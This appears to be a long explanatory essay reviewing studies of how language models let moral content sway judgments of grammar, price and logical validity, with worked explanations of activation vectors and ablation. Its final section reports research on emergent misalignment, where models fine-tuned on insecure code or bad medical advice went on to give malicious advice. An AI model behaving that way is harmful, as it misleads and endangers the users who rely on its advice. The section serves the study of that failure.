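Something besides recognised harm seems to have lowered Mistral's marks for harmful essays. When Kim and colleagues asked it to label the essays, it identified only 34 per cent of the harmful ones as harmful. If it had given all of those the lowest possible mark and treated the rest like ordinary essays, the average for harmful essays would have been about 1.3 points lower than for ordinary ones, but the actual difference was 1.54. Mistral must therefore have marked down essays that it did not label as harmful, perhaps because they were badly written or argued. It could also be more sensitive to harm when marking than when labelling.

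### Validity and plausibility

Logic, like grammar, has firm rules. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if the premises and conclusion are false. If all canines were cats and all canines were dogs, it would follow that some dogs are cats. People often reject valid arguments like this because the conclusion is absurd.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models for the same mistake. They wrote 1,280 two-premise arguments, half with true conclusions and half with false ones. These are the results for Qwen2.5 32B when it had to answer immediately.

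| Argument | Conclusion | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100% |
| Valid | False | 61% |
| Invalid | True | 68% |
| Invalid | False | 98% |

The model did 39 percentage points better on valid arguments when the conclusion was true, and about 31 points better on invalid ones when the conclusion was false. The average, 35 points, measures how much plausibility affected its judgments of validity. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the average fell to about 10 points. In Qwen3 14B, it fell from 21 points to 1.

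These results are strong evidence that models can confuse a checkable standard with another desirable quality, although none of them concern morality. Cho and colleagues took the first number a model produced as its rating, so the model couldn't first count the errors or recall the price in writing. Reasoning might therefore reduce moral contamination, but this isn't certain, since reasoning made models rely more on style in the Deep Value Benchmark.

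Bertolazzi and colleagues made one comparison related to morality. They found directions in the models' activations that tracked validity, plausibility and whether a request was harmless. In the two models they describe in most detail, the similarity between the validity and plausibility directions was 0.48 to 0.64, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between validity and harmlessness was within 0.2 of zero, so these models don't seem to represent a valid argument as a harmless one. But a harmless request is only loosely related to a morally good act, and the arguments were about things like dogs and labradors. A direct test would use valid arguments with repugnant conclusions.

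### Moral psychology stories given to models

People are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful, a pattern known as the Knobe effect. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tests models for this effect with 80 stories, half with harmful side effects and half with helpful ones. In one story, Bill knows that a gadget will kill babies but doesn't care, and he releases it to meet a deadline. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether he caused the deaths intentionally.

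Each model was tested before and after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for harmful side effects than for helpful ones.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.05 | 1.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.09 | 3.08 |
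| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

In an earlier study, 22 people who rated 20 of the same stories showed a gap of 3.15. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning introduces the bias and that models often exaggerate it. However, the models may not have been able to do the task properly before fine-tuning. Their average ratings were all between 3.5 and 5.6, whether the side effect was harmful or helpful, as we'd expect if the ratings depended little on the story. Testing these models on stories about obviously deliberate and obviously accidental acts would show whether they could use the scale.

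The comparison with people is also weak because it included only 22 of them. The gap in the large German study was so wide that Gemma 2 27B's may not be much wider. A model that answers as people do may also have only learned how they use the word "intentionally", and that usage may not be a mistake.

Each model answered every question 283 times, with some randomness in its choice of words, but this is not like asking 283 people. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), researchers repeatedly gave GPT-3.5 Knobe's story about the chairman. Every answer about the harm assigned him "a lot of blame", and 99.2 per cent of those about the benefit assigned him "a lot of praise". Repeating a question measures one model's answer more precisely, but it doesn't show how much answers would vary between models.

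In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether non-moral content sways moral judgments, much as the bitter drink experiment did in people. They put short passages before moral questions. Some were unpleasant, such as a description of a foul smell, and others were neutral or pleasant. In easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, the unpleasant passages made Llama 3.2 3B more than 30 percentage points less likely to choose the moral action.

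Neutral passages also made Llama 3.2 3B less likely to choose it. Compared with neutral passages, the unpleasant ones lowered the probability by only a little over 10 points, even in the most affected model. Most of the drop in Llama 3.2 3B therefore seems to come from adding irrelevant text of any kind. Qwen3 4B was also over 15 points more likely to call other people's everyday actions wrong with the unpleasant passages than with the neutral ones. GPT-4.1 showed no significant shift in either test that involved judging other people.

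No published experiment seems to have given models the stories about stolen banknotes or a murderer's sweater. The studies of preference and grading described here also don't test whether wrongdoing changes which of two meals a model says tastes better. A researcher could easily test the effect of stolen money with a question that has a right answer, by asking how many $2 bottles of Pepsi a $50 note will buy and varying only whether the person holding the note earned it or stole it.

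## Where in a model does the overlap arise, and can it be removed?

Researchers can read an open-weight model's activations while it produces a rating, and change them to see whether the rating changes. Cho and colleagues did both to find out why several models gave lower grammar and price ratings to sentences about immoral acts.

### Finding an attribute vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Qwen2.5 7B has 28 layers and produces 3,584 activations per token after each one, so each list marks a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions.

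To find the direction for morality, Cho and colleagues gave the model 48 sentences about very good acts, such as smuggling clean water into a war-torn city, and 48 about very bad ones, such as detonating a nuclear device to cause a tsunami. At each layer they took the activations x at the last token of each sentence, averaged them within each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

d = (average x for the good sentences) − (average x for the bad sentences)

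They then divided d by its own length to get u, an attribute vector one unit long. To place a new sentence along this direction, they multiplied each number in its activations by the matching number in u and added up the products:

p = u · x

The result, p, is the sentence's projection, and it is higher the further the sentence lies towards the good end. They made the grammar vector the same way from grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and the price vector from expensive and cheap things.

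Ablation changes the activations before the model goes on to the next layer:

x′ = x − α(u · x)u

Setting α = 1 subtracts the whole projection and leaves the sentence at zero. Setting α = 2 subtracts it twice, which puts the sentence as far from zero as before but on the opposite side. Cho and colleagues call this "double ablation". They applied it to every token, one layer at a time.

The vectors passed some basic checks. Projections on the morality vector correlated with people's ratings of 464 other moral scenarios, and none of the vectors tracked the sizes of animals, the temperatures of US states or the wetness of weather. But the morality vector may contain more than morality. The good and bad acts used for it are completely different events, whereas the sentences for the grammar vector come in pairs that differ only in the error. Many of the good acts involve one person rescuing another,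 and many of the bad ones involve hacking, viruses or weapons, so the vector could partly separate personal events from technological ones, or hopeful events from frightening ones.

### Two overlapping directions

The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how closely their directions match. It is 1 if they have the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the morality and grammar vectors have a cosine of .3, moving an activation 5 units along the morality vector increases its projection onto the grammar vector by 5 × .3, or 1.5.

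Suppose activations had only two dimensions and the morality vector was (1, 0). A grammar vector with a cosine of .3 with it would be about (.30, .95). A grammatical sentence about taking the elevator might lie at (0, 5), and the equally grammatical sentence about leaving children at a rest stop might lie at (−5, 5).

| Sentence | Morality projection | Grammar projection |
|---|---|---|
| Elevator | 0 | 4.8 |
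| Rest stop | −5 | 3.3 |
| Rest stop, morality removed (α = 1) | 0 | 4.8 |
| Rest stop, morality reversed (α = 2) | 5 | 6.3 |

The rest-stop sentence has a lower grammar projection only because of what it describes. Removing morality corrects this, but reversing morality overcorrects it, making the rest-stop sentence seem more grammatical than the elevator sentence.

The overlap works in both directions, because a shift of 5 along the grammar vector would also change the morality projection by 1.5. The overlap alone therefore doesn't explain why immoral acts lowered the models' grammar ratings while errors didn't change their moral ratings. But if an error moved the activations much less than an immoral act does, say by 1 unit, the morality projection would change by only 0.3, which would be hard to detect.

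### What the projections show

In Qwen2.5 7B, the test sentences' projections on the morality and grammar vectors correlated most strongly at layer 21 (.75). People's morality and grammar ratings of the same sentences were almost uncorrelated. As in the models' ratings, both grammatical errors and morality affected the grammar projections, but errors had no clear effect on the morality projections.

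This doesn't mean that the two vectors have a cosine of .75. They could even be at right angles if something about immoral sentences, such as violent vocabulary, shifts the activations along both.

Choosing the layer with the highest correlation also tends to exaggerate the result. This matters little in Qwen2.5 7B, because morality strongly affected the grammar projections at every layer from 14 to 28. The size of the effect is less certain, because two of Cho and colleagues' tables give different results for the same sentences at layer 21. Morality accounted for about three times as much of the variation in the grammar projections as errors did according to one table, and about 1.4 times as much according to figures in the other.

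The tables disagree more seriously about two other models, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B. In one table, errors strongly affected the grammar projections at the chosen layers, but in another they had no detectable effect there or at most other layers. If the second table is right, the "grammar" vector at most layers of these models responded to what a sentence described and hardly at all to its errors. The vector's overlap with morality would then be weak evidence about how the models represent grammar.

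The results for price are harder to interpret. In Qwen2.5 7B, price projections correlated with morality projections at .37 in layer 9 and −.80 in layer 17. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B also had positive correlations in early layers (.25 and .33) and negative ones in middle layers (−.47 and −.56). In the middle layers, objects in immoral scenes therefore tended to have higher price projections. Yet all three models gave these objects lower price ratings, so the ratings can't simply be a readout of the price vector in those layers.

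The examples used to build the price vector may explain the negative correlations. The expensive items include a superyacht and a private island, while the cheap ones include a rocking horse and a plastic Easter egg. The vector could therefore partly separate grand things from homely ones, and a sentence about adopting three siblings would land on the homely side no matter which piano it mentioned.

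Cho and colleagues found what they call a consistent pattern in further Gemma and Qwen models, with exceptions. Qwen3 14B's price ratings had followed morality closely, but at the layer the researchers chose for this model, neither the morality of the act nor the price of the object clearly affected the price projections. The method therefore did not find, at that layer, what had lowered the model's ratings.

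### What happens when morality is reversed

Projections can't show whether the moral information affects the ratings, but ablation can.

When Cho and colleagues reversed the morality vector in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the model's grammar ratings moved closer to people's. The correlation between its price ratings and retail prices rose from .20 to .55 at the best layer. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B showed similar improvements. The same intervention did not consistently change ratings of animal size, temperature or wetness, so it doesn't seem to have disrupted the models in general.

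This is the best evidence that moral information interferes with the other judgments, because the experimenters changed only the activations. Surprisingly, they had to reverse the vector. Ordinary ablation did not reliably reduce the models' agreement with people even on moral ratings, so Cho and colleagues used only double ablation in the main experiments.

If the vector contained all the moral information that affects price ratings, reversing it should not make them more accurate. Suppose a model's rating is the true price plus some amount for morality. Reversing the vector would make the rating the true price minus that amount. Because price and morality are almost unrelated in the test sentences, this would distort the ratings as much as before. Immoral scenes would now raise the ratings, and the correlation with price would stay about the same.

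The improvement makes more sense if some of the moral information lies outside the vector. If an immoral scene lowered an object's score by 3 points, half through the vector and half through other parts of the activations, removing the vector would restore 1.5 points. Reversing it would restore all 3, because the vector would then add 1.5 points and offset the 1.5 still lost through the other parts.

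The moral ratings support this explanation. After the reversal, Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings still correlated with people's at .68, down from .92. If the vector had contained everything the model used to produce these ratings, the model would have rated good acts as bad and the correlation would have become negative.

On this account, moral information interferes with price and grammar ratings, and double ablation offsets the interference instead of removing it. The offset would be too small at some layers and too large at others, which fits the uneven results across layers. Cho and colleagues measured success only by how closely the ratings matched the right answers. They could test this account by checking whether the ratings still followed morality after double ablation, and in which direction. Double ablation of a random direction of the same size would be another useful control.

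Even at the best layer, price accounted for only about 30 per cent of the variation in Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings. The reversal also made the model's moral judgments worse, so a developer would have to apply it only while the model was making non-moral judgments.

### Embedding models

Companies don't release the activations of closed models, so Cho and colleagues examined embedding models from OpenAI and Google, which turn each text into a single embedding. They built each vector by subtracting the embeddings of contrasting phrases, such as "morally virtuous" minus "ethically depraved" for morality and "well written" minus "ungrammatical" for grammar.

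In OpenAI's model, the morality and grammar vectors correlated at .58, while a control vector for physical movement correlated with each at only .04. The sentences' projections onto the grammar vector correlated more strongly with people's moral ratings (.68) than with their grammar ratings (.14). Google's model gave similar results (.59 and −.09). Google's price projections correlated with morality at .62, but OpenAI's showed no positive correlation.

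Cho and colleagues suggest that the closed chat models may still have entangled representations even though their ratings don't show it. The evidence is weak. The grammar vector barely detects errors, so it isn't measuring grammar. Phrases such as "well written" and "without honor" also express general praise and blame, so a sentence about a kidney donation could lie closer to the words of praise for that reason alone. Embedding models also serve a different purpose from chat models. GPT-5.4's grammar ratings correlated at .96 with people's grammar ratings and at only .07 with morality, so it must have information about errors that the embedding doesn't capture.

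### Training text, post-training and size

Cho and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from the training text, in which people use "good" for deeds, sentences and bargains alike. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. A direct test would be to train two small models, one on ordinary text and the other on a copy in which "good" and similar words are replaced with a separate word for each kind of value.

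Post-training is another possible cause. It trains chat models to give answers that people approve of, which could teach them to treat everything people approve of alike. Cho and colleagues compared three chat models with their base versions, which had only learned to predict text, to see whether the overlap exists before post-training. Base models are bad at using rating scales, so the comparison used projections.

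All three base models showed significant correlations between morality and both other kinds of value, so some overlap can appear without post-training. Post-training can evidently change the relationship a great deal, though, and Cho and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the overlap was equal before and after. The correlations were about the same in the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B, where they differed by .09 for grammar and .05 for price. They differed by .15 and .58 in Gemma 2 9B, and by 1.07 and 1.31 in Mistral Small 24B. Correlations range from −1 to 1, so a difference of more than 1 means that one version of Mistral had a positive correlation and the other a negative one.

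Superposition, in which a model overlaps concepts because it has too little room to keep them apart, is another possible explanation, but an unlikely one. It should be worse in smaller models, yet across models the correlation between moral and grammar ratings was almost unrelated to the number of parameters (r = .03) or activations per token (r = −.05), and the results for price were similar. A space with thousands of dimensions can also hold an enormous number of directions that are nearly at right angles, so models probably have enough room.

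Models trained on more text showed less overlap between morality and grammar (r = −.71), but not between morality and price (r = −.06). Cho and colleagues attribute the first result mainly to one model family, Qwen3. They think something about how each company trains its models matters more than scale, because models in the same family tend to resemble each other. Nobody can yet say what it is, because there are only a few families to compare and they differ in many ways.

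### A general dimension of good and bad

People's ratings of words overlap in a similar way. As *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) describes, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues had people rate words on many scales and found in 1957 that three dimensions often summarised the answers: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (tense or relaxed). These dimensions leave out most of what a word means. Someone who knew a word's exact position on all three still wouldn't know whether it was a noun or a verb.

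*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* tests whether language models have the same dimensions. The researchers used the lists of numbers that represent single words in Gemma 3 models before any layer has processed them. They built directions for 28 scales, such as kind to cruel and beautiful to ugly, and placed 301 words along each. The words' positions correlated with people's ratings at between .3 and .7. Three dimensions accounted for 40 to 55 per cent of the variation across the 28 scales, and the most important was again good versus bad. Pairs of scales that people treated as similar also tended to have overlapping directions in the model, many with cosines between .1 and .3.

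The researchers then moved words along one direction and asked the model about another. For example, they moved "winter" towards "beautiful" and checked whether the model now associated it more with "kind" than with "cruel". The more the two directions overlapped, the larger the side effects were, as in the worked example above. In the smallest model, the side effects averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned scales.

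Evaluation doesn't seem to be specific to English. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) compared directions for emotional qualities across languages in a multilingual embedding model, and the direction from unpleasant to pleasant was the most similar.

These studies make it less surprising that moral, grammatical and financial value overlap in a model. They also show that some overlap is useful. In the Gemma study, applying a transformation that separates overlapping directions reduced the match with people's word ratings by about 20 per cent. A model without any overlap would not reflect the fact that people associate softness with kindness.

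But a shared dimension in word associations doesn't have to cause mistakes. People have it too, and they still rated grammar almost independently of morality. It becomes a problem when a model can't set the general impression aside to apply the specific standard a question calls for.

### One evaluation system, many standards

Two studies suggest that models use much of the same machinery for different judgments. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5 14B to support or oppose 175 statements on subjects such as abortion. The direction along which the model's activations varied most correlated strongly with its decision (r = .89). Pushing the activations along this direction also changed whether the model called news headlines positive or negative. It affected choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect",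 but not between "apple" and "banana".

The same direction separated true statements from false ones on questions such as whether "a" comes before "b". When Lu and colleagues pushed the model towards a wrong answer and prompted it to reason first, its reasoning often included false reasons for that answer. For example, its reason for placing "ice" before "house" alphabetically was that "i" comes before "h". Prompting a model to reason before it rates a sentence may therefore not protect the rating if the moral content has already shifted the model along this direction.

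Lu and colleagues found similar results in eight models and concluded that models represent "good" and "true" on a shared axis. But they measured activations at the last token, just before the model answered, so the axis may represent agreement, or a readiness to say "yes", more than goodness. They partly recognise this by calling it the "valence-assent axis". They tested only post-trained models and did not test judgments of beauty.

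The more careful study is *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026). They wrote pairs of phrases that each differ on only one standard. "Comforting a crying child" and "mocking a crying child" differ morally, while greeting the host of a party and avoiding the host differ in etiquette. Other pairs concerned prudence, beauty or the quality of evidence. Five people who didn't know the intended categories checked the pairs, and 227 pairs passed.

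Fourteen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, completed each phrase followed by "is" or "is morally", and the researchers compared the probabilities of words such as "good" and "wrong". In each model, they had already identified the ten attention heads (components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones) that seemed most specific to moral answers. These heads mattered about as much for the other standards. With "is morally", their share of the effect was the same on moral pairs as on the other pairs (a ratio of 1.00). With "is" alone, the ratio was 0.90. When the phrase ended in "is morally", disabling the heads weakened the models' preference for the better phrase by 23 per cent on moral pairs and 28 per cent on the others.

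Liga and colleagues also computed one good-minus-bad direction from the moral pairs and another from the non-moral pairs. The cosine between the two ranged from .72 to .94, far above the .3 in the worked example. Adding the non-moral direction to the activations made all 14 models judge moral phrases more favourably too. The pattern across heads was much the same in base and post-trained models, which supports Cho and colleagues' view that the overlap begins before post-training.

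The models could still tell the standards apart. When Liga and colleagues asked what each phrase was "a matter of", every model chose the same standard as the human judges for 81 to 92 per cent of the prompts. A model can therefore use one system to decide whether something is good or bad and still hold information about which standard applies. Contamination could occur when that information has too little influence on the answer. The study doesn't test this, because none of its pairs set two standards against each other, as a kind act done with terrible manners would. It also leaves out grammar and price.

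Other results suggest limits to the idea of a single "goodness" direction. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' logic experiments, the directions for valid arguments and harmless requests barely overlapped. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that directions for different moral concerns share a component about twenty times as large as the one shared by comparable non-moral concepts. That could mean morality has its own direction, but moral statements are also emotionally charged, and the study did not test whether the shared component reflects morality or a general feeling of good and bad.

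### A possible link to emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models trained on one narrow kind of harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could start behaving badly in unrelated ways, such as giving malicious advice. They called this emergent misalignment. Cho and colleagues propose that this happens because different kinds of value already lie close together in the model before the harmful training, so pushing the model towards one kind of bad would also push it towards the others.

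They plan to test this hypothesis, and the evidence so far is mixed. In its favour, Soligo and colleagues (2025) extracted a misalignment direction from each of several models trained on different harmful datasets. The directions were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above .8. We'd expect this if different kinds of harmful training all push a model along one existing direction.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes a case where ablating a misalignment direction taken from another model failed. The researchers trained one copy of OLMo 3.1 32B on insecure code and another on bad medical advice. The medical copy behaved better when they ablated its own misalignment direction, but worse when they ablated the direction from the insecure-code copy. They argue that emergent misalignment depends on the training data, including whether the data are code or advice.

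OLMo 3.1 32B is also one of the two models whose price ratings followed morality most closely. If close overlap between kinds of value produced a single direction for all misbehaviour, this model should have been a good place to find it. The one failed transfer counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, though it doesn't refute the hypothesis as a whole.

Insecure code is badly made as well as dangerous to other people, so emergent misalignment might be a case of technical badness spreading to morality, whereas Cho and colleagues found that morality influenced judgments of grammar and price. Insecure code and bad medical advice are also both kinds of harm, so finding similar directions for them doesn't show that bad grammar or a low price lies in the same direction.

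A more direct test would be to train models to write ungrammatical but harmless sentences and then check whether they give worse moral advice. If the hypothesis is right, the advice should worsen most in the models whose morality and grammar vectors overlapped most before training.
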